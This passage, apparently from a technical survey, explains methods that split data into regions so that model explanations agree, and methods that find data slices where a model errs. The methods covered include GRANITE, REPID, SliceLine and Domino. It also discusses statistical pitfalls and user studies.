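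The attempt succeeds completely in the toy model, where splitting on both X₂ and X₃ gives four regions and the model is a plain sum in each. For instance, where both features are 1, the model is 3X₁ + 1 + 2X₄, and every method describes it the same way.

### How GRANITE chooses the cuts

The developer first picks two explanations that ought to agree, such as ICE curves and the partial dependence plot. GRANITE then looks for regions that bring them together:

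1. It takes a sample of cases, usually 1,000. For each feature and each pair of cases, it runs the model on a mixed case, with that feature's value from one case and all the other values from the other.
2. From these predictions it computes both explanations, and averages the squared difference between them over the cases, adding up the features.
3. For each feature, it sorts the values into up to 40 bins and tries the bin edges as places to cut. It recomputes the disagreement on both sides of each cut.
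4. It makes the cut that leaves the least disagreement, then repeats the search on each side.
5. When no more cuts are possible, it works backwards and undoes those that achieved too little.

The first step requires ten million predictions for ten features and 1,000 cases, but it happens only once. GRANITE can then restrict an explanation to a region by averaging the stored predictions for the cases inside it. Computing the predictions took less than ten seconds on artificial models with up to 30 features. Memory is a tighter limit, because doubling the sample quadruples the number of stored predictions.

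A branch stops growing when it reaches a maximum depth set by the developer, when it has fewer than 40 cases (each region must keep at least 20), or when its disagreement falls below a threshold, by default 0.05. The last step also uses this threshold as the penalty for an extra region. Because the threshold is in the same units as the disagreement, 0.05 is large for a model that predicts probabilities but negligible for one that predicts hundreds of bike rentals. A developer should therefore rescale the model's outputs before relying on the default.

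The published formula wrongly adds up the average disagreement in each region without weighting the regions by size. A reimplementation that follows it can therefore reject useful cuts. Suppose a region has an average disagreement of 9 and a cut splits it into two halves that average 6 each. The disagreement has fallen by a third, but the sum is 12, so the algorithm as printed would reject the cut. Weighting each half by its share of the cases gives 6, which counts as an improvement.

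Developers can also set GRANITE to remove only interactions among three or more features, since a plot of two features is still readable. In one test, a model used X₁ and X₂ together when X₃ was positive, and X₁ and X₄ together when X₃ was negative. GRANITE split the data once, at X₃ = 0, which left one interacting pair on each side. Removing the pairs as well would have taken many more splits, because X₂ and X₄ vary continuously.

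### Results on bike rentals, a robot arm and diabetes

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE mainly on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from ten features describing the time and weather. The dataset covers about 17,000 hours. The model's typical error was 43 rentals, against a standard deviation of 181 in the data, so readers can probably learn something from its patterns about real cyclists as well as about the model.

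The overall plot for the hour of day was a poor summary because individual ICE curves departed widely from it. Splitting the data into three regions, by hour and by whether it was a working day, explained much of this spread. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Early on working mornings, no feature made much difference. The year mattered more than the temperature on working days, but less than the temperature on other days after the early morning.

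The importance methods also disagreed most sharply about the working-day feature. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model gets, ranked it second of the ten features. A conditional version, which shuffles values only among similar cases, gave it no importance. Both results make sense, because the model uses the feature, but its value can be worked out from the day of the week and the holidays, so a new model could do without it. After GRANITE split the data, both methods gave the feature no importance inside the regions because, like X₂ in the toy model, it had become part of the boundary between them.

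To measure the overall gain, the researchers found regions on training data and computed the disagreement that remained on test data. These are the averages over five runs for a model made of boosted decision trees, as a percentage of the disagreement before any cut:

| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 30 | 12 | 4 |
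| Permutation importance and importance without interactions | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Conditional and marginal effect curves | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results, and the worst figure with up to eight regions was 16 percent. One or two well-chosen cuts therefore removed most of the conflict for this dataset. Because test data were used, the regions are unlikely to have merely fitted noise.

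But closer agreement between methods does not necessarily mean a better explanation. In a region with a single case, no feature varies, so every effect is zero and all methods agree perfectly. Small regions come closer to that extreme, and the table does not show how much of the agreement is due to this rather than to a real gain in clarity. The researchers also did not test whether people understood the model better with the regions than without them.

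The approach works less well on the other datasets. A neural network that predicted the position of a robot arm from eight joint angles needed eight regions, which leaves the reader with 64 curves. When the researchers allowed pairs of features, four regions were enough, although the explanations of one pair still disagreed strongly in two of them. In the other two, the joint effect of that pair was positive in one and negative in the other, a pattern that would have been hard to find by eye. In general, GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, because an effect that changes gradually, for example with age, gives no natural point at which to divide the data.

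A study of diabetes progression grouped ten features into demographics, body measurements and laboratory results. Body measurements ranked slightly higher overall, but laboratory results mattered far more for patients with a low body mass index. A clinician might find this useful, though the dataset has only 442 patients and the regional rankings are based on few of them.

### REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees

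GRANITE generalises several earlier methods, each corresponding to one choice of explanations to compare. Herbinger was also lead author on two of them, REPID and GADGET, and Laberge, GRANITE's second author, led the work on FD-Trees.

REPID explains one feature at a time. It looks for regions where the ICE curves for that feature lie close to their average. *REPID* (2022) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the effect of x₂ depends on two other features. In the formula that generates the data, each unit of x₂ changes the outcome by these amounts:

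| | x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 0 | 16 | 0 |
| x₁ at or below 0 | 8 | −8 |

Each cell holds about a quarter of the cases, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for every case. A cut on x₃ gives average slopes of 12 and −4 and removes 80 percent of the variance in the slopes. A cut on x₁ would remove only 20 percent. A method that minimises the disagreement should therefore cut on x₃ first and then on x₁, which recovers all four groups. The developer can also see from the order of the cuts which interaction is stronger.

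Running REPID separately for ten features, however, may produce ten different sets of regions. GADGET finds one set for several features together. It also works with Shapley values and with accumulated local effects, a kind of plot that avoids unrealistic combinations of correlated features. According to *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), which introduced GADGET, a model inside the final regions is approximately a sum of single-feature effects if the cuts have removed enough of the interactions. The regional plots average to the overall plot when weighted by region size, so a developer can show both without contradiction. For example, slopes of 12 and −4 in two equal halves average to 4.

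FD-Trees, from 2024, use the same kind of cuts but can compare any two of the pure, Shapley and full effects. The choice of pair matters less than it may seem, because the three effects differ only in how much of each interaction they credit to a feature: none, an equal share or all of it. Cuts that remove the interactions therefore make all three the same.

None of the three methods targets the conflict between marginal and conditional explanations. An older method, transformation trees, targets it, but only for one feature at a time. GRANITE mainly adds a single framework for both causes of conflict, and support for groups of features and overall importance scores as well as effect curves. In the published experiments it still minimises one cause at a time, so a developer who cares about both has to run it twice or combine the two goals.

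### Regions built from similar explanations

GRANITE and its predecessors make each cut on a single feature. Other methods explain individual cases first and then group the cases whose explanations look alike. The resulting regions can reflect patterns that no single cut would capture, but they are often harder to describe.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) introduces E-Map, which keeps the conditions readable by using boxes. It is designed for models with two possible outputs. The user chooses some features and a range for each, which together define one large box. At every corner, E-Map finds the nearest point where the model's output would flip and measures which features matter most for crossing that boundary. If the results at the corners differ by more than a set tolerance, it cuts the box in half along the feature where they differ most, and repeats. Finally,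 it merges boxes with similar results, so one region can consist of several boxes.

For a heart disease model, one region covered people aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364. Cholesterol had a weight of 0.68 there, age 0.26 and an electrocardiogram result 0.06. In another region, the electrocardiogram had the largest weight. A doctor would find this easy to use with three features, but with 20, each region is a box with more than a million corners. E-Map checks only the corners, so it can miss a change in the middle of a box.

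On two small medical datasets, E-Map's explanations correctly predicted the model's output for 86 and 88 percent of sampled points. Summaries made with LIME or Shapley values from four typical cases did so for 49 to 62 percent. The points were sampled evenly over the box, so some describe very unlikely patients. E-Map's explanations were also about five times as long, with 60 numbers compared with 12. Those lengths are consistent with a test on three features, although the paper describes the test as using all the features.

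Chowdhury and colleagues also compared E-Map with MUSE in a study of ten students who had each completed at least one undergraduate course in machine learning. The students used both kinds of explanation to answer questions about models of heart disease and divorce. Their accuracy was 8.5 percent higher with MUSE when they predicted the model's label for a case, but 46 percent higher with E-Map when they named the main features in a region, such as people over 30.

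The second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers marked those answers against LIME explanations, which E-Map is designed to approximate. E-Map also prints the weight of each feature, so the students only had to copy the answer, whereas with MUSE they had to infer importance from the rules. Seven of the ten found E-Map more informative, but only three found it easier to understand. The researchers conclude that E-Map is "unarguably" the better choice for learning which features matter in a region, but a test on ten students with a favourable answer key does not support so strong a claim. The results do fit a more modest view, that rules help people predict outputs and weights help them name important features.

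Shapley values can reflect a model's behaviour outside the region of interest, as in the earlier example with feature 6, and averaging them over a group does not remove this error. CohEx, the cohort method of Meng and colleagues, therefore recomputes the local explanations using only members of the group, regroups the cases by their new explanations, and repeats until the grouping stops improving.

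Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with REPID and with VINE, an older method that clusters explanations without regard to where the cases lie. They adapted REPID to use the same local explanations as the others. In the bike rental task, they scrambled the model's outputs outside each group and measured how far the group's explanation moved. The shift was 0.5 for CohEx, 2.5 for REPID and 3.6 for VINE, so CohEx's explanations depend much less on how the model behaves outside the group. They also varied less within each group, but that comparison is less fair. Shapley values are usually smaller when they compare a case with similar cases instead of with all cases, and smaller numbers vary less.

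REPID had the clear advantage of producing the same groups every time on the bike data, while the groups from CohEx changed a lot between runs. CohEx also assigns each case to the nearest of several central points, so its groups have no short description. CohEx suits a developer who wants an accurate account of a group and can tolerate vague borders. An auditor who has to state in writing whom a finding applies to would do better with REPID's cuts on feature values.

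Amoukou and Brunel group cases by feature importance, which they measure as how much worse predictions of the true outcome become without a feature. They train one model with all the features and another for each feature left out, so ten features require eleven models. Each case then has ten importance scores, and a standard clustering algorithm groups cases with similar scores. The average scores of a group serve as the explanation for all its members.

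These averages have a clear meaning and a well-developed statistical theory, including methods for measuring their uncertainty. Shapley values for single cases lack these advantages, and positive and negative contributions can cancel and hide a feature that matters. But the scores describe how useful a feature is to models trained to compute them, which may differ from how a deployed model uses it. In the bike data, the working-day feature would score close to zero because the retrained model could reconstruct it from the weekday and the holidays. Such a score could badly mislead an auditor checking whether the deployed model uses a forbidden feature.

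Placing a new case in a group is also awkward, since cases with similar importance scores may not have similar features. The published rule assigns the case to the group with the smallest total distance to its members. Taken literally, this favours small groups. A case would go to a group of 10 members at distance 5 (total 50) rather than a group of 100 members at distance 1 (total 100). Using the average distance would avoid this problem.

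### Regions defined by the model's output

A rule in a method such as MUSE describes what the model does when the rule's conditions hold, but not when they don't. If a rule reads "smokers over 50 are high risk", a doctor may assume that other patients are not, which the rule doesn't support. Two recent methods instead start from the model's output and look for the region that produces it.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for regions that support both conclusions. Their method learns an input region A and an output region B together. It scores each pair by multiplying the share of cases inside A whose output falls in B by the share of cases outside A whose output falls outside B.

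Suppose a model rates 90 percent of smokers over 50 as high risk, and 20 percent of everyone else. That region scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, where 0.8 is the share of other patients not rated high risk. Suppose the model also rates every patient over 80 as high risk, along with 45 percent of younger patients. The region of patients over 80 has no exceptions but scores lower, at 1 × 0.55 = 0.55. A developer who wants to know what separates patients rated high risk from the rest learns more from the first region.

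The score needs a reasonable number of cases both inside and outside the region. Chen and colleagues show that with only one of each, even a badly wrong region can score a perfect 1. The method searches by following the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. It therefore suits developers with full access to a neural network, but not outside auditors who can only submit cases and read the results. The researchers propose using it to see how a region moves after further training, which would be a natural check before a developer releases an update.

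All the methods so far estimate a region's properties from a sample, so they can miss exceptions outside it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a network gives the same class to every possible input in a region. The tool starts from one case, such as a patient whom the network classifies as high risk. It writes the network as logical and arithmetic constraints and adds the false statement that this patient gets some other class. A solver then proves that the constraints contradict one another.

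The proof usually doesn't depend on the patient's exact values. Craig interpolation uses the proof to derive a weaker condition that still leads to the contradiction. This condition defines a region, and the proof holds for every point in it, including combinations of values that no patient in the data has. The condition can also relate features to one another, such as age to cholesterol, so the region may have slanted sides instead of being a box.

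For a heart attack model with 13 features and one layer of 50 neurons, computing a region this way took 0.04 seconds per patient. An older method, which widens the permitted range of one feature after another, took 0.53 seconds and needed about 40 proofs instead of one. It also left about a fifth of the features fixed at the patient's exact values, while the new regions usually allowed all of them to vary. Neither kind of region contained the other, so an expert may learn something from both.

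The regions are hard to read, however. In the heart model they had 51 inequalities on average, compared with about 9 for the older method. With one version of the technique, a thorough clean-up cut the 51 inequalities to about 4 but took 17 seconds per patient. For two larger networks, the thorough clean-up did not finish within the two-hour limit, and a lighter one helped only a little where it finished. The larger of the two classifies images of handwritten digits and has 200 hidden neurons, which is tiny by current standards. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of layers, so the method suits small networks in settings where a single exception would matter.

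A proof about a network doesn't show that the network is right. In one plot, the heart model's predicted risk rises with age and with *lower* blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues present this as a pattern that resembles the real world, but a cardiologist might see a fault in the data or the model, since high blood pressure is a well-known cause of heart attacks. Either way, the plot is useful because the cardiologist can be sure that the network behaves this way throughout the region.

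### How developers explore groups of explanations

Most of these methods have not been tested with their intended users. The best evidence on how developers explore such groups comes from *SUBPLEX*, an interactive tool for programming notebooks. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) designed it during a year of work with a retail finance company, where they read five data scientists' notebooks to find out what the tool should do.

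SUBPLEX clusters cases with similar local explanations and shows each case as a dot on a map. Bars beside the map show which features matter in each cluster. The developer can merge or split clusters, circle some dots to make a new group, and send any group back to the notebook for further analysis.

In three trial uses, an expert from the company examined neural networks trained on the credit records of 6,600 applicants. The first network relied on different features in five clusters, such as recent credit enquiries in one and the age of the accounts in another. The expert produced the second network by replacing the most useful features with random numbers and retraining. This network had no clear basis for its decisions on about two thirds of the applicants and relied on a clean payment record for the rest.

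In the third trial, which was closer to debugging, the expert added meaningless random features to the data and looked for clusters in which the network used them. Applicants who fitted none of the main patterns were the most affected. An overall importance ranking could easily have missed this, because the group was small. The expert planned to generate more training data resembling these applicants, and warned colleagues about using the model for unusual cases.

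Chan and colleagues then interviewed five other data scientists, with three months to five years of experience, for an hour each. The participants explored the credit example and talked about what they saw. They constantly compared the clusters, and when an unexpected feature had a high score, they suggested causes such as overfitting, leaked data or a faulty explanation method. They were also drawn to the dots far from any cluster. Seeing several groups side by side seems to have made them more critical of the model and the explanations.

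Participants trusted the map least. Several asked what its axes were, and one said the space "seems quite abstract to me right now". The map has no meaningful axes, since it only places similar explanations close together. Participants wanted to export the numbers and check for themselves how the tool had formed the groups. This gives some support to methods such as REPID and GRANITE, whose regions a developer can state and check without a map.

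The interviews had no tasks with right answers, so they cannot show whether SUBPLEX helped anyone find more faults or find them faster, and they covered only one dataset. But the trial uses suggest that a developer who removes cases that are hard to explain may be removing the ones most worth examining. In the first trial use, the expert deleted a cluster of applicants for whom no feature had a high score, treating them as noise. In the third, applicants of much the same kind turned out to be the ones whose decisions depended on random numbers.

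## Finding regions where the model fails, and naming them correctly

A model can be accurate in a region where a feature changes its effect, so developers need a separate search to find its mistakes. They search cases with known outcomes for slices on which the model does worse than it does overall. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that the model's average error on such a slice exceed its average error on all the data by a chosen margin, and that the slice's members have enough in common for a person to interpret it. The search should use data that the model did not see in training, because a neural network often fits its training data almost perfectly and so makes few mistakes on it.

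Naming a region correctly is easy in tabular data, where a region such as "over 80 and lives alone" is already defined in words. With photographs, a program can collect images on which the model fails, but a person still has to describe what the images have in common, and people often get this wrong.

### Searching tables for weak slices

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which starts with slices defined by one predicate, then tries two, and so on. It reports a slice if the model's loss is higher inside the slice than outside. Loss is a penalty that grows when the model is confidently wrong. The difference must be statistically significant and have a large effect size, meaning that it is large compared with how much the loss varies from case to case. An effect size of 1.0 is a difference of one standard deviation. Slice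 Finder does not add predicates to a slice that passes, because the shorter description already covers more people.

Slice Finder was tested on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on 30,000 people. The first three slices were married people (14,065 cases, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463 cases, 0.52) and wives (1,406 cases, 0.46). The husbands and wives total 13,869, so together they are nearly the same people as the married slice, and a developer should treat the three results as one. Slice Finder removes a slice that only adds predicates to one already reported, but it doesn't check whether two features carry the same information.

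A search that stops early can also miss the exact region where the model fails. For *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis built an artificial dataset in which errors occurred only where three yes-or-no features were all equal. With its default settings, Slice Finder reported the six slices in which two of the features matched, such as a = 1 and b = 1, then stopped. It found the two slices defined by all three features only after the researchers raised the required effect size.

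DivExplorer checks every slice of a dataset above a minimum size and compares an error rate in the slice with the rate in the whole dataset. It finds the slices with the same kind of algorithm that MUSE uses to collect its candidate conditions. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Of the people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 8.8 percent as high risk. Among African-American men, the figure was 15.0 percent, and among those aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, it was 30.8 percent. Among African-American men with no prior offences, it was 9.7 percent, close to the overall rate. An auditor could use these comparisons to see where the disparity is concentrated.

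A complete search produces too many results to read. In the census data, DivExplorer found 4,534 slices. Dropping every slice with a predicate that changed the error rate by five percentage points or less left 40.

Pastor and colleagues also ran a study with 35 undergraduate computer science students. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data in which they had relabelled everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender, then asked the students to pick the five slices most affected by errors. With DivExplorer's results, 89 percent of the students named at least part of the relabelled group, compared with 37.5 percent with LIME explanations and 20 percent with only a sample of right and wrong predictions. Most students who used Slice Finder named only part of the group, again because the search had stopped early. Each condition had only about nine students, and real faults are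 rarely as clear-cut as a planted one.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a method that guarantees to find the highest-scoring slices. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (error ratio − 1) − (1 − α) × (size ratio − 1)

The error ratio is the slice's average error divided by the overall average, and the size ratio is the number of cases in the dataset divided by the number in the slice. In the earlier example, the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, including 30 of the 60 who are over 80 and live alone, so that slice has an error ratio of 5 and a size ratio of 16.7. With α at 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm use in most of their experiments, the slice scores about 3.0. With α at 0.5, it scores about −5.8.

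SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. When its weight parameter α is 0.5, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset. The published algorithm uses 0.5 by default, so a developer who copies it will get an empty list and may conclude that the model has no weak slices. Even when α is 0.95, a slice with 1 percent of the cases must contain more than 6 percent of the errors to be reported.

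The guarantee is practical because adding a predicate never makes a slice larger, as in Apriori, or raises its total error. This limits how high any narrower slice can score, so SliceLine skips slices that cannot reach the top of the list. On census data with about 2.5 million rows, it still evaluated 12,021 slices with two predicates and 27,288 with three.

### How thousands of tests produce false alarms

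A test at the usual 5 percent level wrongly flags a harmless slice up to one time in twenty. Chung and colleagues calculate that with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸).

Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of cases in every group, so it has no weak slices at all. A developer has 10,000 cases and tests 5,000 slices of 100 cases each. A typical slice contains 10 errors, but some contain more by chance:

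| Errors in a slice of 100 | Chance for one harmless slice | Expected number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.0% | 200 |
| 20 or more | 0.2% | 10 |
| 23 or more | 0.01% | 0.6 |
| 26 or more | 0.0004% | 0.02 |

At the 5 percent level, the test flags any slice with 16 or more errors, so the developer gets about 200 false alarms. The worst slice will probably have 22 or 23 errors, more than twice the average, and it is usually easy to think of a reason the model might do worse on that group. The overlap between slices does not change the expected number of false alarms.

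The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. A slice is then flagged only if its result is significant at the 0.001 percent level, which takes at least 26 errors in 100 cases. This removes almost all false alarms but also misses many real problems. If the model's true error rate in a slice were 20 percent, a sample of 100 cases would reach that threshold only about 9 percent of the time.

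Fresh data avoids much of this loss. The developer could take the ten worst slices and collect 400 new cases from each. A harmless slice that made the list by chance should produce about 40 errors, because the new cases played no part in its selection, while a slice with a 20 percent error rate should produce about 80. Chance typically shifts these counts by only six to eight, so the two are easy to tell apart. If new cases are too expensive, the developer can set aside part of the data before the search, but the slices will then be smaller.

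Slice Finder uses a more flexible correction called alpha-investing, which treats the permitted risk of false alarms as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each significant result earns some back. Unlike Bonferroni, alpha-investing doesn't need the number of tests in advance, so it suits a developer who keeps asking for more slices. Slice Finder spends the whole budget on each test, which works well only if the real problems come early. Chung and colleagues therefore test the slices with the fewest predicates and the most cases first.

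They did not apply this correction in their main comparisons, where they assumed for simplicity that every slice was significant. This matters little for the slice of 14,065 married people. But a variant of Slice Finder that uses a decision tree listed one slice of only seven people, with an effect size of 0.58, and another of only five, with an effect size of 1.07. If the loss varies about as much inside these slices as outside, testing each slice on its own gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.04, and neither would be significant after correction for a large search.

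DivExplorer reports a test statistic, t, for each slice, but Pastor and colleagues describe no correction for the number of slices. The high rate of wrong high-risk ratings among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences has a t of 7.1, which would remain significant after correction for millions of tests. The finding that the gap for African-American men nearly vanishes among those with no prior offences has a t of only 2.8. Chance produces a value that extreme about once in 200 tests, so an auditor should check this result on other defendants before relying on it.

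SliceLine has no significance test. By default, it requires a slice to contain at least 1 percent of the data and at least 32 cases. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because slices must be this large, the list of results is short and people inspect it manually. They are right about their largest datasets. One percent of 2.5 million people is about 25,000, and chance would shift an error rate of 10 percent by only about 0.2 points in a group that large. But with 10,000 cases the minimum is 100, the size of the slices in the example above. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a minimum size with a p-value threshold, which is safer for small datasets if the threshold accounts for the number of tests.

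### Grouping images by content and error

Most methods for images start from embeddings, because photographs do not come with features such as age that a program could use to define slices. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm can use them to group similar images. Ordinary clustering would put all the giraffes at a waterhole together, whether or not the model recognises them. Error-aware clustering also takes the model's predictions into account, so it tends to group images that look alike and that the model gets wrong.

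Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, describe and test two such methods, which had the best results on earlier benchmarks. One of them, Domino, uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate network that gives similar embeddings to an image and a sentence that describes it. Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds, to the embeddings, predictions and true labels together, then reports the clouds in which predictions and labels differ most.

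PlaneSpot uses embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under test and adds the model's confidence in each prediction. It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large clusters. For example, a cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8 (0.4 × 20), while a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors scores 6.4 (0.8 × 8).

CLIP was built to match images with text, so clusters of its embeddings may be easier to describe in words. The embeddings of the model under test reflect the distinctions that model makes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that auxiliary models such as CLIP have no connection to the internal logic of the model under test, and that explanations relying on them can be inaccurate or biased. The concern is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show whether developers end up with true beliefs about the model.

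### How often people name the right group

Johnson and colleagues ran such an experiment with 15 students studying full-time for computer science degrees. All had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience. The model was a neural network that detects objects in everyday photos. The researchers chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and looked only at photos that contained the object, so every error was a failure to detect it.

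For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices, and the researchers made four more as a baseline by picking photos at random from the model's errors. Three students saw each of the 60 slices. A student looked at the first 20 photos of a slice, with red borders around the errors, and wrote a slice hypothesis, which is a written description of a group on which the model underperforms. The student also marked the photos that matched the description and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Each student did this for 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. In total, the students wrote 180 hypotheses.

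Unlike most earlier evaluations, this one checked whether the hypotheses were true. For each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photos of the object by how well they matched the student's description. They then checked the top 80 by hand, without seeing whether the model had detected the object, and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's detection rate on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photos of the object. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136 to test.

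Of these, 70 were correct, or 51 percent. The table also shows the results of two alternative ways of checking the hypotheses.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses, main check | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct, compared with all photos of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct, with a different search for matching photos | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

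In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) and reached it only with the different search. The order of the three was the same in every check, but the share of correct hypotheses varied a lot, so Domino's 73 percent depends on the check used.

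The researchers dropped 16 untested hypotheses for Domino and 9 for random errors, which could have distorted the comparison. The published percentages fit 32 correct hypotheses out of 44 for Domino, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 of 51 for random errors, though the group sizes in the paper's appendix differ slightly and add up to 138. Even if all the dropped Domino hypotheses were wrong and all the dropped random-error hypotheses were right, Domino would still lead by 53 to 45 percent.

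The statistical tests treat the hypotheses as independent, although each student wrote 12 and three students described each slice, so the p-values are probably too small. Some verdicts are also uncertain. If the model detects an object 70 percent of the time, a sample of 15 photos will show a rate at least 20 points lower about one time in twenty by chance. Still, the study gives reasonable evidence that Domino helps people with this kind of training form true beliefs about a model, and that about a quarter of the beliefs they form with it are false.

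Researchers had often judged such methods by whether people could find a description that fitted most of the images in a slice. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that this predicts whether the description is correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent overall.

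People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one where they all wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30 percent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. A developer working alone will usually see only one of several plausible explanations for a slice, so a team could have several people describe it separately and then test each description.

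The students had no expertise in the subject and did not need any to recognise a giraffe. Radiologists looking at scans that a model had misread might agree more often, or notice things that a developer would miss.

### Why a slice chosen for its errors misleads

Suppose a dataset has 200 photos of giraffes near zebras, and the model detects the giraffe in 160 of them. That is 80 percent, about the same as for giraffes in general. An error-aware method looks for similar images with many errors, so it may put 18 of the 40 failures and 2 of the successes into one slice. The developer sees a coherent set of 20 photos of giraffes with zebras and a detection rate of 10 percent, and would naturally conclude that the model is worse at detecting giraffes when zebras are nearby. That conclusion is false, because the slice leaves out the other 180 photos, including 158 successes.

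Johnson and colleagues think this is why coherence did not predict correctness, and they regard it as a natural result of designing methods to return high-error groups. They did not test this explanation separately, and their instructions may also have contributed. They asked for a description that fitted as many of the photos as possible, and a vague description fits more photos than a precise one. "A giraffe outdoors" might match all 20 photos in a slice, but it would also match most of the giraffes that the model detects correctly.

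Slices in a table do not have this problem, because a predicate such as "age is over 80" selects every case that satisfies it, whether the model was right or wrong. Their error rates can be too high only by chance, as in the 5,000 tests above. An image slice's error rate can also be too high because the slice contains only part of the group that its description names. A significance test on the 20 photos would not detect this, because the model really does make far more errors than average on them.

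A false hypothesis about where a model fails can be expensive to act on. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that wrongly believes its self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. The company might pay for more test drives in snowy places or delay its launch there, and training the model on the extra photos could make it perform worse on other groups of images.

### Testing a slice hypothesis

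The remedy is to start from the description and collect new cases that fit it, including those the model gets right. The description has to be precise enough for someone else to apply. "Stop signs far from the camera" is too vague because two people may disagree about what counts as far. The developer should decide in advance how large a performance gap would matter, because it is tempting to accept whatever turns up.

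Ideally, the developer would label a random sample of photos by whether they belong to the group, then compare the model's accuracy on photos inside and outside it. This takes a lot of work when the group is rare. If 5 percent of giraffe photos include zebras, someone has to look through about 2,000 to find 100. A search tool is faster but can distort the result. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the model detected broccoli in 88 percent of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked as the most typical, but in only 58 percent of all broccoli photos. CLIP may rank photos higher when the object is in plain view, which also makes the object easier for the model to detect. The researchers compared one set of search results with another so that the bias would affect both.

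This does not solve the problem completely. A trial with five hypotheses compared the usual search with one that looked for photos closer to the student's description than to a plain description of the object. Among the photos that really matched, the model's accuracy was 47 percent with the first search and 30 percent with the second. A developer who uses a search tool should try at least two search methods and see whether the conclusion changes.

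For text, a language model can do the sorting. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for developers who already suspect a specific failure, for example that a filter for toxic comments does badly on texts about Muslims. A keyword search would miss comments that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer turns the developer's description of the texts into a yes-or-no question, asks a language model that question about every text in the dataset, and returns the texts that get a "yes". With the settings used in most of the paper's tests, sorting 6,000 comments took about 13 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

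SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups that people had already labelled. A significance test on the human labels showed that the models did worse than average on 7 of the groups. The same test on SemSlicer's groups found all 7, plus one false alarm, which involved an incomplete group of texts about gay people. One model's accuracy was 63.8 percent on the texts SemSlicer selected, but 70.6 percent on the human-labelled group, slightly above its average of 69.4 percent.

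This is a good result for an inexpensive tool, though slightly weaker than it looks. Both tests used the same texts, so they were likely to agree. Yang and colleagues also tested all 26 groups at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the 7 may be false alarms. The human labels were imperfect too. When the researchers examined 40 texts that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake, they decided that 24 did belong.

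A developer should then look for counterexamples. People tend to look for cases that support what they already believe, and most tools encourage this by retrieving the examples most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools retrieve cases that contradict the hypothesis, but they have not tested whether this helps. For the giraffe hypothesis, the most useful counterexamples are giraffes near zebras that the model detects and giraffes without zebras that it misses.

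The second kind can show that a hypothesis is true but gives the wrong reason. Suppose the model detects 50 percent of distant giraffes and 90 percent of nearby ones, and that zebras make no difference. If 80 percent of the giraffes with zebras are distant, but 20 percent of those without zebras are, the model will detect 58 percent of giraffes with zebras and 82 percent of those without. This gap will appear again in any new sample, so the hypothesis passes. But adding more photos of zebras to the training data would do little to help unless many of them also showed distant giraffes. To find this out, the developer has to compare the detection rates for distant giraffes with and without zebras.

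### Naming the failures of generative models

A language model can receive almost any text as input, so no fixed dataset covers all the ways it might fail. But new test cases are easy to make, because a program can write more questions of the same kind.

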